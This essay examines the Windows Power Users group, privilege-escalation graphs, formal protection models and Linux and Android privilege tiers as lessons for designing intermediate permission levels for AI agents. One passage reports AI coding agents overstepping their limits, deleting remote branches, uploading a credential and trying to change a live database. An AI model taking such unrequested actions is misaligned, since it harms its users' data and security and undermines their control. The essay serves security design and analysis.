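# The Windows Power Users Group as a Precedent for Intermediate Permission Tiers for AI Agents

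## Windows accounts, the Power Users group and AI agents' tools

Power Users was a built-in security group in Microsoft Windows that ranked between Users, the group for ordinary accounts, and Administrators, whose members control the whole machine. Microsoft included it in the first release of Windows NT in 1993 and removed nearly all of its extra rights in Windows Vista, after security specialists had pointed out that its members could make themselves administrators.

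Developers of AI agents, systems in which an AI model acts on a computer on someone's behalf, face a similar design choice. They want permission levels between read-only and full access. Whether such a level can keep an agent within its limits depends on how the operating system controls access, and Windows is a well-documented example.

### How Windows controls access

An account is the identity under which a person or program uses the computer. A group is a named set of accounts, so an administrator can grant a permission to all of them at once. Microsoft's *Access control overview* gives the example of a Finance group with permission to read and write a file named Payroll.dat. That permission is stored in the file's access control list, which records the accounts and groups that may read or change the file. Printers have such lists too, so an office can let everyone print but let only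 a few people change the printer's configuration. Microsoft's *What Are Security Descriptors and Access Control Lists?* describes the same scheme for devices, background services and the keys of the registry, the database where Windows and its programs keep their settings.

User rights, by contrast, belong to the account and not to any one object. They include shutting down the computer and changing its clock. Some override access control lists, as Microsoft's *User Rights* explains. For instance, the person who makes the office backups has to copy every file, including files whose lists would otherwise deny that person access.

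*A Black-Box Tracing Technique to Identify Causes of Least-Privilege Incompatibilities*, by Chen, Dunagan and colleagues, describes how Windows controls what a program can access. Windows keeps a token for each person who logs on, which records the account, its groups and its user rights. Every program that the person starts inherits the token. When the program tries to open a file, Windows compares the token with the file's access control list and grants or refuses the request. This comparison ignores the program's purpose, so a card game that an administrator starts has the power to rewrite Windows, as does an attacker who takes over the game.

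A service is a long-running program with no window of its own, which Windows can start when the computer boots, according to Microsoft's *Introduction to Windows Service Applications*. The print spooler, for example, is a service that queues documents for the printer. Services also need accounts, and many use Local System, a built-in account as powerful as an administrator. The services that came with Windows 2000 ran under it by default. Microsoft's *LocalSystem Account* notes that the account's token includes membership of the Administrators group, and that most services do not need so much power. A Windows machine therefore has very powerful programs running even when no administrator is logged on.

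### Why Windows had a middle group

The 16-bit versions of Windows had no security groups. Everyone who used the machine effectively had an administrator's powers, as Raymond Chen recalls in *Power to the Power User*. People were used to installing software, sharing folders and choosing which program opened each kind of file. In *Leaving the Administrator Behind*, Wes Miller writes that "functionally, there was no security" in those early versions, and adds that this was not terrible in the home. Software makers assumed that the user owned the computer and that every program was for all of the computer's users.

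Windows NT introduced accounts with restricted rights, but people were slow to adopt them. Mark Russinovich writes in *Inside Windows Vista User Account Control* that the setup process steered people towards using the built-in Administrator account or another account in the Administrators group. Software makers also had little reason to adapt, because programs for the 32-bit consumer versions of Windows ran on Windows NT too, and most companies did not rebuild them just to suit its security rules. Miller dates the change to Windows 2000, when many makers of consumer software first paid attention, and to Windows XP, which ended the older consumer line.

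The faults that stopped programs from working under a restricted account were mostly mundane. A program might save its preferences in its installation folder or the machine-wide part of the registry, which ordinary users could only read, instead of the logged-on user's part of the registry. Aaron Margosis writes in *Problems of Privilege* that the most common cause was that developers wrote and tested their code while logged on as administrators, so the misplaced writes always succeeded for them. Miller's daughter had a game that tried to install a custom player every time she ran it, and it stopped with a fatal error under her ordinary account.

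The design of Windows itself kept some users in the Administrators group. In Windows XP, changing the time zone required the same user right as changing the system clock, on which security protocols rely. Employees who travelled with a laptop needed that right to see their appointments in local time. Russinovich reports that even companies that had moved their desktop staff to restricted accounts left travelling staff in the Administrators group for this reason alone.

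Chen and colleagues cite a Microsoft article that listed 188 programs needing administrator rights, and their examples range from a children's game to the tax software TurboTax. They also modified Windows XP to record each security check that succeeded for an administrator but would have failed for anyone else. Three two-hour recordings of office work on one machine each produced between 2,049 and 2,717 such checks, out of roughly 315,000 to 423,000 that involved the user's token. That is well under one per cent, and some of these checks were harmless requests for access that a program could do without. Software therefore depended on administrator rights at only a few points, but a single failed write could stop a program.

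Most people responded by working as administrators all the time. When a program failed, the error message was often misleading, and starting each troublesome program separately under an administrator's account was a nuisance.

The Power Users group was meant to spare people that choice. Raymond Chen describes its original purpose as giving users enough power to work on Windows NT much as they had on Windows 3.1. Windows 2000 also used the group to keep older programs working. Microsoft's white paper *Default Access Control Settings in Windows 2000* explains that the previous version, Windows NT 4.0, had granted much of its access to Everyone, a group whose membership administrators could not control. Windows 2000 gave ordinary users much tighter permissions and gave Power Users at least the access that ordinary users had held before. Any program that had worked for an ordinary user of Windows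 NT 4.0 should therefore work for a Power User of Windows 2000.

### The three ranks in Windows 2000

Much of Windows 2000's security depended on the default permissions of three groups, and Microsoft described both an ideal for each group and what happened in practice.

Administrators were "all-powerful" because they could grant themselves any right they lacked. Ideally, people would use an administrator account only to install, update or repair the operating system and to set critical machine-wide options such as the password policy, but they often needed one to install and run older programs.

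Members of the Users group, at the other end of the range, could run programs that an administrator or a Power User had installed, but they could not alter Windows, the program files, machine-wide settings or anyone else's data. Microsoft wanted everyone who was not maintaining the machine to belong only to this group, but most older programs would not run with its limited permissions.

Power Users were meant to handle every task not reserved for administrators, such as installing ordinary programs and customising settings shared by all the machine's users. Older software caused problems here too, because many installers tried to replace operating system files, which Power Users could not do. The table shows which of the three groups had each of the main default powers listed in Microsoft's white paper.

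| Action | Users | Power Users | Administrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install programs for everyone on the machine | No | Yes, unless the program changes Windows files or adds a service | Yes |
| Change the system clock | No | Yes | Yes |
| Create accounts and groups | No | Yes, but can change only those they created | Yes, and can change any |
| Share folders on the network | No | Yes, except administrative shares | Yes |
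| Create and manage local printers | No | Yes, including printer drivers | Yes |
| Start and stop services | No | Only services that do not start automatically | Any |
| Install services and other device drivers | No | No | Yes |
| Set password and audit policy | No | No | Yes |
| Read other users' private files | No | No | Yes |
| Take ownership of any file | No | No | Yes |

Several of these entries resulted from generous access control lists. Power Users could modify the Program Files folder, where most software is installed, and much of the machine-wide part of the registry that holds programs' settings. They could also add new files to Windows' own system folders, but could only read the files that the first stage of Windows setup had placed there. Microsoft designed the permissions this way to let older programs put their own files in the system folders, as they often did, while keeping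 Power Users from modifying the system files already there.

An administrator could adjust some of this, for example by withdrawing the group's right to change the clock. But Microsoft offered no way to switch off the group's built-in powers over accounts, shares and printers.

Microsoft's *Default security settings for groups*, which covers Windows Server 2003, states that Power Users have no permission to add themselves to the Administrators group, but warns that the permissions older programs require could let a member gain complete control in other ways.

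In the white paper, Microsoft called the group a "convenient, but insecure, backward compatibility mechanism" for customers to use until they had programs that met the Windows 2000 Application Specification, a set of published software requirements. Programs that met these requirements ran properly for ordinary users. Few existing programs worked under the new defaults, but Microsoft argued that the internet had changed the threats and that a fixed, secure baseline gave developers something definite to build for and test against. It expected customers to favour software that did not need the rules loosened.

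In keeping with that plan, the group had no members by default. On a fresh installation of Windows 2000 with the NTFS file system, which supports access control lists, a new account without administrative rights was subject to the stricter rules for Users. But when a machine was upgraded from an earlier version, as Microsoft later described, Windows added the Interactive group to Power Users so that existing programs would keep working. Interactive includes whoever is logged on at the machine itself, so Power Users became the normal level of access on those computers.

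An administrator with a clean installation and older programs that did not work for ordinary Users could either move people into Power Users or apply a template that loosened the permissions of Users. Microsoft acknowledged that both options reduced security, but the template did not grant the group's fixed powers over accounts and shares. Many organisations nevertheless chose the group. Russinovich, in *The Power in Power Users*, called it a common way for IT departments to move staff towards least privilege without the inconvenience of a fully restricted account. Least privilege is the principle that people and programs should have only the rights their work requires. Staff in Power Users could still install software and change the time zone. These departments were using a stopgap for old programs as a security measure, which Microsoft's own white paper did not support.

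### AI agents and tool calls

An AI agent is an AI model that acts by calling tools, such as a file editor, a command line, a browser or an outside service. In an example from OpenAI's *Function calling*, a developer tells the model that a weather tool exists and that it needs a location. When someone asks about the weather in Paris, the model produces a structured request that names the tool and gives Paris as the location. The developer's application runs the corresponding code and returns the result, and the model then either answers or requests another tool. An agent repeats this loop as many times as the task requires. The model never runs anything on its own, as Anthropic's *How tool use works* stresses; other software carries out each request and can first check whether it is permitted. The operating system also has its own check, since any command an agent requests on a Windows PC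 runs under some account, with that account's token.

The most cautious setting asks a person to approve every command and every change to a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which concerns the company's programming agent, says this prevents users from starting a large task and walking away. People also tire of the questions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts and that a quarter of interactive sessions begin with the checks switched off. Allowing everything is also risky, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from an internal log of incidents. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches, separate lines of work on a project's code, from a remote server. Another uploaded an engineer's login credential to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to change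 a live database. Anthropic attributes all three to overeager models that took initiative their users had not intended, and it describes the mode it built in response as "a middle ground between manual review and no guardrails".

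## What it means for a middle tier to be bounded

An account's permissions cover only what it may do directly, not what it can achieve through other accounts and programs on the same machine, some of which are far more powerful. A middle tier with limited permissions can therefore still give its holder an administrator's powers.

### Nominal rights, effective authority and bounded tiers

A tier's nominal rights are what its written rules allow its holder to do directly. For a Windows group, these are its user rights and its entries in access control lists. A tier's effective authority is everything its holder can bring about, including through other accounts and programs. It always includes the nominal rights and is usually larger. For example, a user who can only send documents to the print spooler has no direct access to the printer but can still get pages printed.

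A middle tier is bounded if its effective authority falls short of full control, which is the position of a Windows administrator, who can acquire any right he or she lacks. Boundedness guarantees only that granting the middle tier does not amount to granting the top one, so a bounded tier can still be dangerous. For example, an account that can delete every document in a company is bounded if it can never alter Windows or anyone's permissions.

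Whether a tier is bounded also depends on what counts as full control. For a Windows group, the natural standard is control of the machine, but for an AI agent it may be control of its user's account, which already has access to the user's files and often to their email and saved passwords. An agent that can run any command under that account has full control of it, even if the agent never becomes an administrator.

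### Escalation as a path between accounts

In 2006, Russinovich examined whether members of the Windows Power Users group could gain administrator rights without exploiting security flaws such as buffer overflows, in which oversized input overwrites a program's memory. He reasoned that, without such a flaw, an account can escalate only if it can configure code of its choice to run under a more powerful account, such as Administrators or Local System. It might change a file that the more powerful account executes, make one of that account's programs load a different code library, or add a program to those that start automatically under that account. He found that Power Users met this condition on standard installations of Windows.

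The criterion follows from how programs inherit tokens, because anyone who can choose what a powerful account runs can use that account's rights for any purpose.

Russinovich's criterion describes a single step, but escalation may take several. To capture this, draw a graph with a node for each account, and an arrow from account A to account B if A can change what B runs. Write N(A) for A's nominal rights and E(A) for its effective authority. Let R(A) be the set of accounts that lie on some path of arrows starting at A, including A itself. Then:

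- E(A) includes N(B) for every account B in R(A).
- If R(A) includes an account with full control, A is not bounded.

Suppose an office computer has three accounts and two files relevant to this example. The Clerk account belongs to a member of staff, the Reports account runs a program that prepares sales reports overnight, and the System account has full control.

| File | Who may edit it | Reason for the permission | What happens to the file |
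|---|---|---|---|
| Layout script | Clerk | To change how the reports look | Reports runs it every night |
| Start list | Reports | To schedule its own jobs | System starts every program on it each morning |

An administrator who reviews these permissions one at a time will probably find nothing wrong. Clerk can change a script, but the script runs under Reports, which cannot install software or open anyone's private files. Reports can change the start list, but nobody logs on as Reports, and that account runs only the company's reporting program and script.

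Together, however, the permissions form a path from Clerk to Reports to System. Whatever Clerk writes in the layout script runs with the rights of Reports, including the right to edit the start list, and every program on the start list runs with full control. Clerk therefore has the effective authority of an administrator, despite nominally having the right to edit only one file.

Removing either permission would break the path. The path would also break if the reporting program only read fonts and headings from the layout file and never executed its contents. Clerk would keep the same access to the same file, but the arrow to Reports would disappear. Working out effective authority therefore requires knowing what each program does with the files it opens, as well as what the access control lists allow. Similarly, if an agent may edit a project's files but must ask before running a command,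 its limits depend on whether the user or an automatic process later runs one of those files.

An arrow is useful only if the other account runs the altered code, so a path through an administrator who never logs on cannot be used. An account can also gain administrator rights without altering any code, if it is allowed to reset an administrator's password or edit the membership of the Administrators group. Russinovich could leave these routes out because Windows gave Power Users neither power, but a complete graph needs arrows for them too.

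*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes a chain of this kind made up only of permissions. In its example, to find out whether a user named O'Hara could gain access to a certain file, one should check whether O'Hara already has access, then whether O'Hara may change the rules for access to the file, then whether O'Hara may change who can change those rules, and so on.

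### Least privilege and the limits of automatic checking

Saltzer and Schroeder's article is also a standard reference for the principle of least privilege, which they defended on practical grounds. Limiting a program's privileges reduces the damage it can do when it goes wrong. It also gives privileged programs fewer chances to interact in unintended ways, and leaves fewer programs to audit if someone misuses a privilege.

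The principle of least privilege limits rights to what a job requires, and some jobs require a lot. If someone's work includes installing services that run under Local System, the smallest set of rights that allows it may already amount to full control. A tier can therefore follow the principle and still be unbounded. Saltzer and Schroeder presented their design principles as warnings, not absolute rules. They also noted that it is hard to show that a system prevents all unauthorised use, because one has to show that its designers anticipated every possible threat.

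In *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman asked whether an algorithm could do the checking. Their model uses a table called an access matrix, with a row for each subject, such as a running program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights to the object. A fixed set of commands can change the table. Each command tests whether certain rights are present and, if they are, adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. In one example, a process called Sam creates two files and, as their owner, gives another process, Joe, the right to execute one and read the other.

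A starting table of permissions is "safe" for a given right if no sequence of commands can put that right into a cell that did not already contain it. Taken literally, this definition is too strict, because a user who can share a file can give someone else a new right to it. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggested removing trustworthy subjects from the table before checking whether it is safe. For a middle tier, that means removing the administrators, who could promote anyone, and checking whether the remaining accounts could produce a new administrator.

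They proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every protection system. The proof uses Turing machines, simple theoretical computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape. It was already known that no algorithm can determine, for every such machine, whether it will eventually enter a particular final state. Harrison and colleagues showed how to build a protection system that imitates any Turing machine:

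- A row of subjects, each of which owns the next, represents the tape.
- The rights that each subject has to itself represent the symbol in that cell. One extra right marks the machine's current state and position.
- Each move of the machine becomes a command that tests for some of these rights and replaces them with others.

The right that represents the final state leaks exactly when the Turing machine enters that state. An algorithm that could always tell whether a right leaks could therefore also tell whether any Turing machine enters its final state, which is impossible.

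People can still prove that a particular system is safe, even though the theorem rules out a universal checker. Harrison and colleagues compared this with the known result that no algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous, although people can prove that a particular programming language's grammar is unambiguous. A stronger version of their theorem shows that even for one fixed set of commands, there may be no algorithm that can judge every starting table. A designer who allows very flexible rules for passing on rights may therefore end up with a system that no tool can fully check.

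Real computers can hold only a limited number of files and accounts, so the question is decidable in principle, but it is still hard. Harrison and colleagues showed that even without commands for creating subjects or objects, the problem is complete for polynomial space, which means it probably takes exponential time to solve in the worst case.

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman found an algorithm for systems in which each command performs only one basic operation, but considered such systems unrealistic. Even their own model of Unix file permissions falls outside this class, because creating a file and recording its owner takes two operations. *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, by Tripunitara and Li, later identified an error in the original analysis of how hard this restricted problem is and corrected the proof.

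Other restrictions are more useful. For the Graham–Denning scheme, a well-known set of rules under which owners control access to their objects, an algorithm can do the check in time that grows with the cube of the input size. Another set of rules allows an even faster check.

### The take-grant model

Researchers developed the take-grant model in response to Harrison and colleagues' negative result, as Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, explains. It represents the whole system as a graph. The nodes are active subjects or passive objects, and the links between them carry rights. Two rights, "take" and "grant", govern how all the others spread, and there are only four rules:

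- **Take:** if x has the take right over y, x can acquire any right that y has.
- **Grant:** if x has the grant right over y, x can give y any right that x has.
- **Create:** x can create a new node and have any rights over it.
- **Remove:** x can give up any right it has over another node.

Suppose for now that every node is an active subject. Then p can obtain a right over q exactly when some subject already has that right and a chain of take and grant links connects that subject to p. Each link can point in either direction.

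Snyder shows why with a short example. Subject *a* has only the grant right over *c*, so *a* can give rights to *c* but cannot take any from it directly. But *a* can create a new node *d*, over which it has both the take and grant rights, and give *c* the grant right over *d*. If *c* cooperates, it can then grant one of its own rights to *d*, and *a* can take that right from *d*.

Checking for such a chain is simple. Lipton and Snyder (1977) showed in *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security* that it takes time proportional to the size of the graph. The conditions are more complicated when the graph also contains passive objects such as files, but the check still takes linear time.

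Assuming that everyone cooperates suits a worst-case analysis, but it can overstate what one person can do alone. Snyder's paper therefore treats theft separately, as a case in which nobody who originally had the right gives it away. To steal a right, a subject must be able to gain the take right over someone who has it. The paper also shows how to calculate the smallest number of subjects who would have to take part.

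This closely matches the graph of accounts. If Clerk can change what Reports runs, Clerk can use every right that Reports has, which is what the take right allows. An ordinary graph search will find every path of such arrows, also in linear time. The number of participants also matters. Clerk needs no accomplice, because Reports and System run the altered files automatically. Most companies would worry much less about a path that required three employees to conspire.

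However, even a fast search is limited by what the graph represents. The take-grant model tracks how rights move but not how information moves. Bishop and Snyder's *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System* (1979) points out that a user who can never get the right to read a file may still learn its contents if somebody else passes them on. The model also needs adapting before it fits an actual operating system. *Practical Take-Grant Systems*, a doctoral thesis at Purdue University, extended the model, used it to look for weaknesses in an existing system, and concluded that it could work for this purpose.

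The graph on a PC also keeps changing, so a tier that was bounded when an administrator checked it may not be bounded a week later. Each new program may bring a service that runs under Local System, along with files and settings that other accounts can edit. Russinovich argued that Microsoft could fix the weaknesses he had found in Power Users, but could not stop other companies' software from introducing new ones as long as the group could install applications.

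### Permission and authority

The results so far leave out most of what programs do, and Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* argues that this is a serious omission. The paper distinguishes a program's permissions, the actions it may perform on things it can access directly, from its authority, which also includes effects it can cause through permitted interactions with other programs. Permissions correspond to nominal rights, and authority corresponds to effective authority.

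In their example, Alice has permission to read a password file and Bob does not, but Alice is allowed to communicate with Bob and sends him copies of the text. Bob therefore has authority to read the file without having permission. That authority depends partly on Alice's behaviour, so a list of permissions is not enough to determine it.

A program's behaviour is hard to predict in general. A cautious analysis assumes that every program will do the worst its permissions allow, but then the only possible answers to whether Bob will ever get access are "no" and "maybe". Miller and Shapiro accept that this approach errs on the side of safety, but object that it treats programs written to enforce security as if they were hostile. They say this led researchers to declare some policies impossible that programmers had already implemented, such as withdrawing access after granting it. They also complain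 that readers often take Harrison and colleagues to have shown that safety is never decidable, when it is known to be decidable for at least three protection systems.

This gives the designer of a middle tier an alternative to granting broad rights. Suppose Reports can no longer edit the start list but can ask a small program running under System to move one of its jobs to a different time. The cautious analysis still gives "maybe", since Reports can influence a program with full control. Someone who reads the program's code might find that it only changes times, and turn the "maybe" into a "no". That conclusion depends on the code being correct and on nobody being able to trick the program into misusing its power, which security researchers call the confused deputy problem.

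Miller and Shapiro also think it unclear whether "least privilege" should mean least permission or least authority, and they use two Unix commands to show how strongly authority depends on a system's design. The command `cp` copies a file. It receives the names of two files as text and opens them itself, so it must be able to open any file the user might name. A user can get the same result by having the command line open both files and pass them, already open, to `cat`, which then needs access only to those two files. Unix still runs `cat` with all of the user's authority, although `cat` doesn't need it for this job.

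A tier is unbounded if its holder, acting alone, can follow a path of arrows to full control. If even the most cautious analysis finds no such route, the tier is bounded unless some software has a flaw. Many real tiers will fall between these cases, and someone will have to examine how the powerful programs behave to tell whether they are bounded.

### Security boundaries and weaker protections

Since a tier's effective authority can change with every update, it also matters whether anyone has committed to keeping it bounded. Microsoft's *Security Servicing Criteria for Windows*, last revised in October 2024, states which separations the company intends to maintain. It defines a security boundary as a logical separation between areas of a system that have different levels of trust. Microsoft intends to issue an update or guidance for a reported vulnerability if it defeats the purpose of a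 security boundary or security feature and is severe enough. Otherwise, Microsoft will by default only consider a fix for a later version of Windows.

The document lists ten boundaries, including those between users, between ordinary programs and the kernel (the core of the operating system), and between virtual machines. Nothing else counts as a boundary unless Microsoft explicitly says so.

Russinovich had similarly distinguished security boundaries from conveniences in his article on User Account Control, the Vista features that let people work without administrator rights and obtain them when needed. He wrote that a security boundary requires a policy that determines what may pass through it. User accounts qualify because one user cannot access another's data without permission. He called User Account Control's elevation prompts a convenience because they make it easier to work safely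 but do not guarantee that malicious software will stay out.

Microsoft uses the term "defence in depth" for features that provide extra protection but have known limitations by design, such as AppLocker, which is meant to stop unauthorised programs from running. These features can make an attack considerably harder. But if someone finds a way around one, Microsoft does not by default issue a fix, so an administrator who relies on it to keep a tier bounded has no assurance that it will continue to work.

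The current Windows group Hyper-V Administrators is a middle tier whose members can manage a server's virtual machines without being full administrators. Microsoft added the group to its list of non-boundaries in January 2020. It says the group is not meant to be a security boundary from full administrators, and that companies should control its membership as they would for any other administrative group. The group is still useful because it gives people the tools for one job without a full administrator's account, but a company should add only people it would trust with the whole server.

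Microsoft also promises to fix flaws that let an account open or alter something without explicit authorisation, but this promise does not cover unwise permissions. In the office example, both edits are explicitly authorised, so Windows would be working as intended when Clerk gained full control. Microsoft would have nothing to fix, and it would be up to the administrator to notice that the permissions allowed this.

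### Linux capabilities

On traditional Unix systems, programs running as the administrator account, called root, bypass all of the kernel's permission checks, while all other programs undergo the full checks, according to the Linux man-pages' *capabilities(7)*. Linux developers tried to create smaller tiers by splitting root's power into parts called capabilities, so that a program can have only the ones it needs. For example, the capability CAP_SYS_TIME allows a program to set the system clock. If an attacker takes over a program that has only this capability, they should not be able to do much more than change the time.

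Kerrisk (2012), in *CAP_SYS_ADMIN: the new root*, argued that the plan had gone wrong. Linux 3.2 had 36 capabilities, but CAP_SYS_ADMIN accounted for 451 of the 1,167 places where the kernel's source code used a capability. Excluding drivers and code for less common types of processor, the share was 167 of 552, or about 30%, compared with 16% when Linux first introduced capabilities. Kerrisk concluded that the game is "more or less over" once a program has CAP_SYS_ADMIN, because that capability is so broad that it offers several ways to gain all the others.

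He attributed the growth to how people develop Linux. Anyone who adds a privileged feature to the kernel has to choose a capability to control it. Creating a new one each time would leave administrators with too many to manage, but developers had little guidance on which existing one to use, and no central authority decided for them. They knew that system administrators would use their features, so they tended to choose the capability with "admin" in its name. It came to resemble root without anyone deciding that it should. The same could happen to any middle tier that is the default place for new permissions.

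A capability that appears only once in the kernel could still let a program take over the machine, because the number of uses measures only how much of the kernel depends on that capability. According to *Spengler: False Boundaries and Arbitrary Code Execution*, on the Linux news site LWN, a review by the security developer Brad Spengler found that 20 of the 35 capabilities that existed at the time could lead to full root privileges. Spengler noted that some of these routes worked generally and others only in certain situations. The same capability can therefore be bounded on one computer and unbounded on another. For example, a reader commenting on Kerrisk's article explained that the power to interfere with messages between programs leads to root only if some program running as root trusts those messages.

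Kerrisk recommended that developers stop adding new kinds of uses to CAP_SYS_ADMIN and move existing ones elsewhere. Developers did move some, including performance monitoring, which got a separate capability in Linux 5.8 to take it out of the "overloaded" CAP_SYS_ADMIN, according to the manual page distributed by Arch Linux. But overall, CAP_SYS_ADMIN's share of all capability uses rose from 38% in Linux 3.2 to just over 45% in Linux 5.2, as Kerrisk reported in 2019 in LWN's *Comments on "CAP_SYS_ADMIN: the new root"*.

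Some readers who commented in 2012 doubted that further splitting would help. One argued that forty capabilities equivalent to root are no better than ten. Another preferred adding new powers to CAP_SYS_ADMIN, which people already knew was equivalent to root, because adding them to a smaller capability could silently give existing programs more power than their administrators intended.

A third reader defended capabilities, having used them mainly to prevent accidents. This reader found it useful to forbid a program to change other people's files even if the program could get around the restriction by switching to the owner's account. A merely faulty program is unlikely to take that extra step. Saltzer and Schroeder recognised this benefit in 1975 but did not count it as security. They wrote that systems without real protection often have features that prevent mistakes, so any breach is likely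 to be deliberate. An unbounded tier can therefore be worth having if the main risk is error, provided that nobody relies on it to stop deliberate attempts to get past it.

### Android's per-app accounts

Android, which runs on the Linux kernel, separates apps with the kind of accounts that Unix created to separate users. It gives each app its own Linux account at installation, and the kernel's ordinary checks then prevent the app from reading another app's private files or interfering with that app's memory. A new app can access little beyond its own data. To use the camera or the contact list, it has to send a request to a system service, which checks whether the app has permission.

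In the graph, an ordinary app has no arrow to another app or to root. It can influence the system services by sending them requests, but it cannot change the code they run. Android's security therefore depends on the kernel and these services behaving correctly, as with the small program that reschedules jobs for Reports.

Flaws in Android's kernel and system services have repeatedly allowed apps to break out of the user accounts that confine them, and some phone owners have deliberately used such flaws to gain root access to their own devices. Google treats these flaws as vulnerabilities and has regularly published fixes since August 2015, although many phones receive them late or not at all. It has also added layers of protection. Android 4.3 introduced SELinux, a set of central rules that restrict even programs running as root, and Android 5.0 enforced it throughout the system. After researchers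 found serious flaws in Android's audio and video service in 2015, Google split it into several smaller services with fewer permissions each.

An app that escapes from its account has exploited a mistake that Google intends to correct, whereas a program that uses CAP_SYS_ADMIN to gain root's other powers may be using only the permissions it was given. No single fix would change that.

Even so, Android has had some weak points by design. Apps from the same developer could share one account, and with it all of each other's access, until Google began phasing out this option with Android 10. Users can also give an app accessibility access, which exists for tools such as screen readers and lets the app read the screen and operate other apps. An app with this access keeps its separate account and still cannot open a banking app's files, but it may be able to read the balance on the screen and press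 the buttons.

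## How Power Users could become administrators

### Warnings before 2006

Microsoft told customers fairly early that the group was unsafe. Article 825069 in its public support Knowledge Base, *A member of the Power Users group may be able to gain administrator rights*, covered Windows 2000, Windows XP and Windows Server 2003. According to the article, the rights that let members run and install older programs also let them install a malicious program and get an administrator or a system service to run it. Microsoft offered no update to correct this. It advised customers, "Do not use the Power Users group", and recommended switching to certified programs, which did not need the extra access.

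The warning had reached the trade press by 2004, when the security columnist Roberta Bragg discussed it in Redmond Magazine's *Power Hungry*. She wrote that putting people in Power Users so they could work on the road or run old software looked like a good application of least privilege, but that a sophisticated member might be able to become an administrator. In her example, the member alters a Start menu shortcut to an administrative tool and tricks an administrator into using it. Bragg still disagreed with Microsoft's advice, because in many cases the alternative was to make the same person an administrator.

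Others thought Microsoft should have gone further. In November 2004, Pavel Kankovsky complained on Full Disclosure, a public mailing list about security flaws, that Power Users were supposed to be less powerful than administrators but were not. He thought the false sense of security this created was itself a vulnerability, though perhaps not in the technical sense, and asked why Microsoft did not simply remove the group. Another contributor, devis (2004), quoted the message and agreed.

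None of these warnings included a count of the routes. In January 2006, *Windows Access Control Demystified* (Govindavajhala and Appel, 2006) reported more than 20 from Power Users to Local System. The two Princeton University researchers had written a scanner that collects the access control lists on a Windows XP machine, and a set of logical rules for working out which accounts can take over others. Together, these automatically build the graph of accounts described in the previous section. The rules assume that an account will run any altered program it is able to run, so some of the routes may never have worked in practice. The researchers did not list the routes because they considered it well known that many existed.

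### Russinovich's survey of May 2006

Russinovich, who ran the Sysinternals website of free Windows tools with Bryce Cogswell, had also read that Power Users could make themselves administrators, but he could not find a detailed description of how. He decided to look for everything the group could change that a more powerful account would run.

Russinovich wrote a tool called AccessChk because checking each file by hand was impractical and the existing tools did not answer his question. AccessChk lists the files, registry keys or services that a given account or group can change in a given part of the system. It takes group membership into account. For example, if a file's permissions allow access to Mark but deny it to the Developers group, and Mark belongs to that group, AccessChk reports that he has no access. The tool finds only nominal rights, so Russinovich still had to work out which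 account ran each item it listed.

He examined standard installations of Windows 2000 Professional with Service Pack 4, Windows XP with Service Pack 2, and the then-unreleased Windows Vista. (A service pack is a large bundle of updates.) He left out servers because companies mostly used the group on workstations. His most detailed results come from Windows XP SP2 in a virtual machine, with nothing installed except VMware Tools, which helps Windows run in one.

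Power Users could create files in most of the folders under the main Windows folder, but this alone did not give them more power. Most of the existing files were protected. Members could change some fonts, logs, help files and pictures, but these did not help them gain more power, and they could not change any device drivers. They could also change a number of programs, but most of these either ran only when somebody opened them or ran with reduced rights.

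The two serious exceptions were the file that contains the Windows kernel and the code library behind the Task Scheduler, a service that runs under Local System. Members could modify both, and a modified kernel could treat them as having every user right. Windows File Protection was supposed to restore altered system files from backup copies that members could not change. Russinovich found a way around it and confirmed that the method worked for the kernel.

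In the Program Files folder, Power Users could not change most of the components that came with Windows, but they could change anything added after the basic installation. On the test machine, this included a VMware service that ran under Local System and the service for a test version of Windows Defender, Microsoft's anti-spyware program. Windows File Protection did not cover these added programs, so they were easier to exploit than system files.

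Being able to change the registry settings for services and drivers would have given Power Users immediate control of Local System, but they could not change anything significant there. They could change most of the registry's program settings, including a list of programs that start whenever someone logs on. Other companies' programs, though not VMware's, might also store the location of their code among these settings, which would give Power Users another way to become administrators.

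Every Windows service has an access control list that determines who can change its settings, including which program it runs. Power Users could change the settings of DcomLaunch, a service that runs under Local System. According to the Windows 2000 white paper, only administrators could install new services, but this restriction achieved little if a Power User could make an existing service run a different program.

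Russinovich concluded that a determined member could become an administrator fairly easily. By the definition in the previous section, the tier was unbounded even on a computer with only Windows installed, because DcomLaunch and the two system files came with Windows.

### Which routes needed an administrator's help

Chen's article on the group gives a broader list of ways a member could gain administrator rights. It includes several that Russinovich did not discuss, such as changing the registration of COM objects (software components that many programs share). The table combines the two accounts and shows which kinds of route worked only if an administrator did something.

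| What a member could change | When the altered code would run | Administrator's help needed? | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel or service files in Windows XP SP2 | When Windows or the service started | No | Russinovich; Chen for the kernel |
| Settings of a Windows service | When the service started | No | Russinovich |
| Another company's service in Program Files | When the service started | No | Russinovich |
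| Printer drivers | When anybody printed | No | Chen |
| Registration of shared components | When a powerful account used the component | Only if no system process used it | Chen |
| Ordinary programs in Program Files | When an administrator opened the program | Yes | Both |
| Start menu shortcuts and file associations | When an administrator clicked the shortcut or opened such a file | Yes | Chen |
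| List of programs that start at logon | When an administrator logged on | Yes | Russinovich |

A company could have reduced the risk from the last three kinds by forbidding administrators to log on at members' machines. Russinovich noted that administrators might rarely or never log on to some computers. But the rule would have been awkward for support staff, and it would not have blocked the routes through services, which needed only a restart.

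### How the group changed between versions

A well-known screen saver flaw in Windows NT 4.0 let users raise their own privileges. Microsoft documented the flaw in 1999 and fixed it before releasing Windows 2000, but Russinovich thought other weaknesses probably existed at the time, apparently without Microsoft's knowledge. His comparison of later versions shows that the weaknesses changed with almost every release.

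| Version | System files that members could change | Services whose settings they could change |
|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 SP4 | Neither the kernel nor the Task Scheduler file | WMI, a Windows management service |
| Windows XP SP1 | Critical files, including the program that hosts many Windows services | WMI and SSDP, which finds devices on a network |
| Windows XP SP2 | The kernel and the Task Scheduler file | DcomLaunch |
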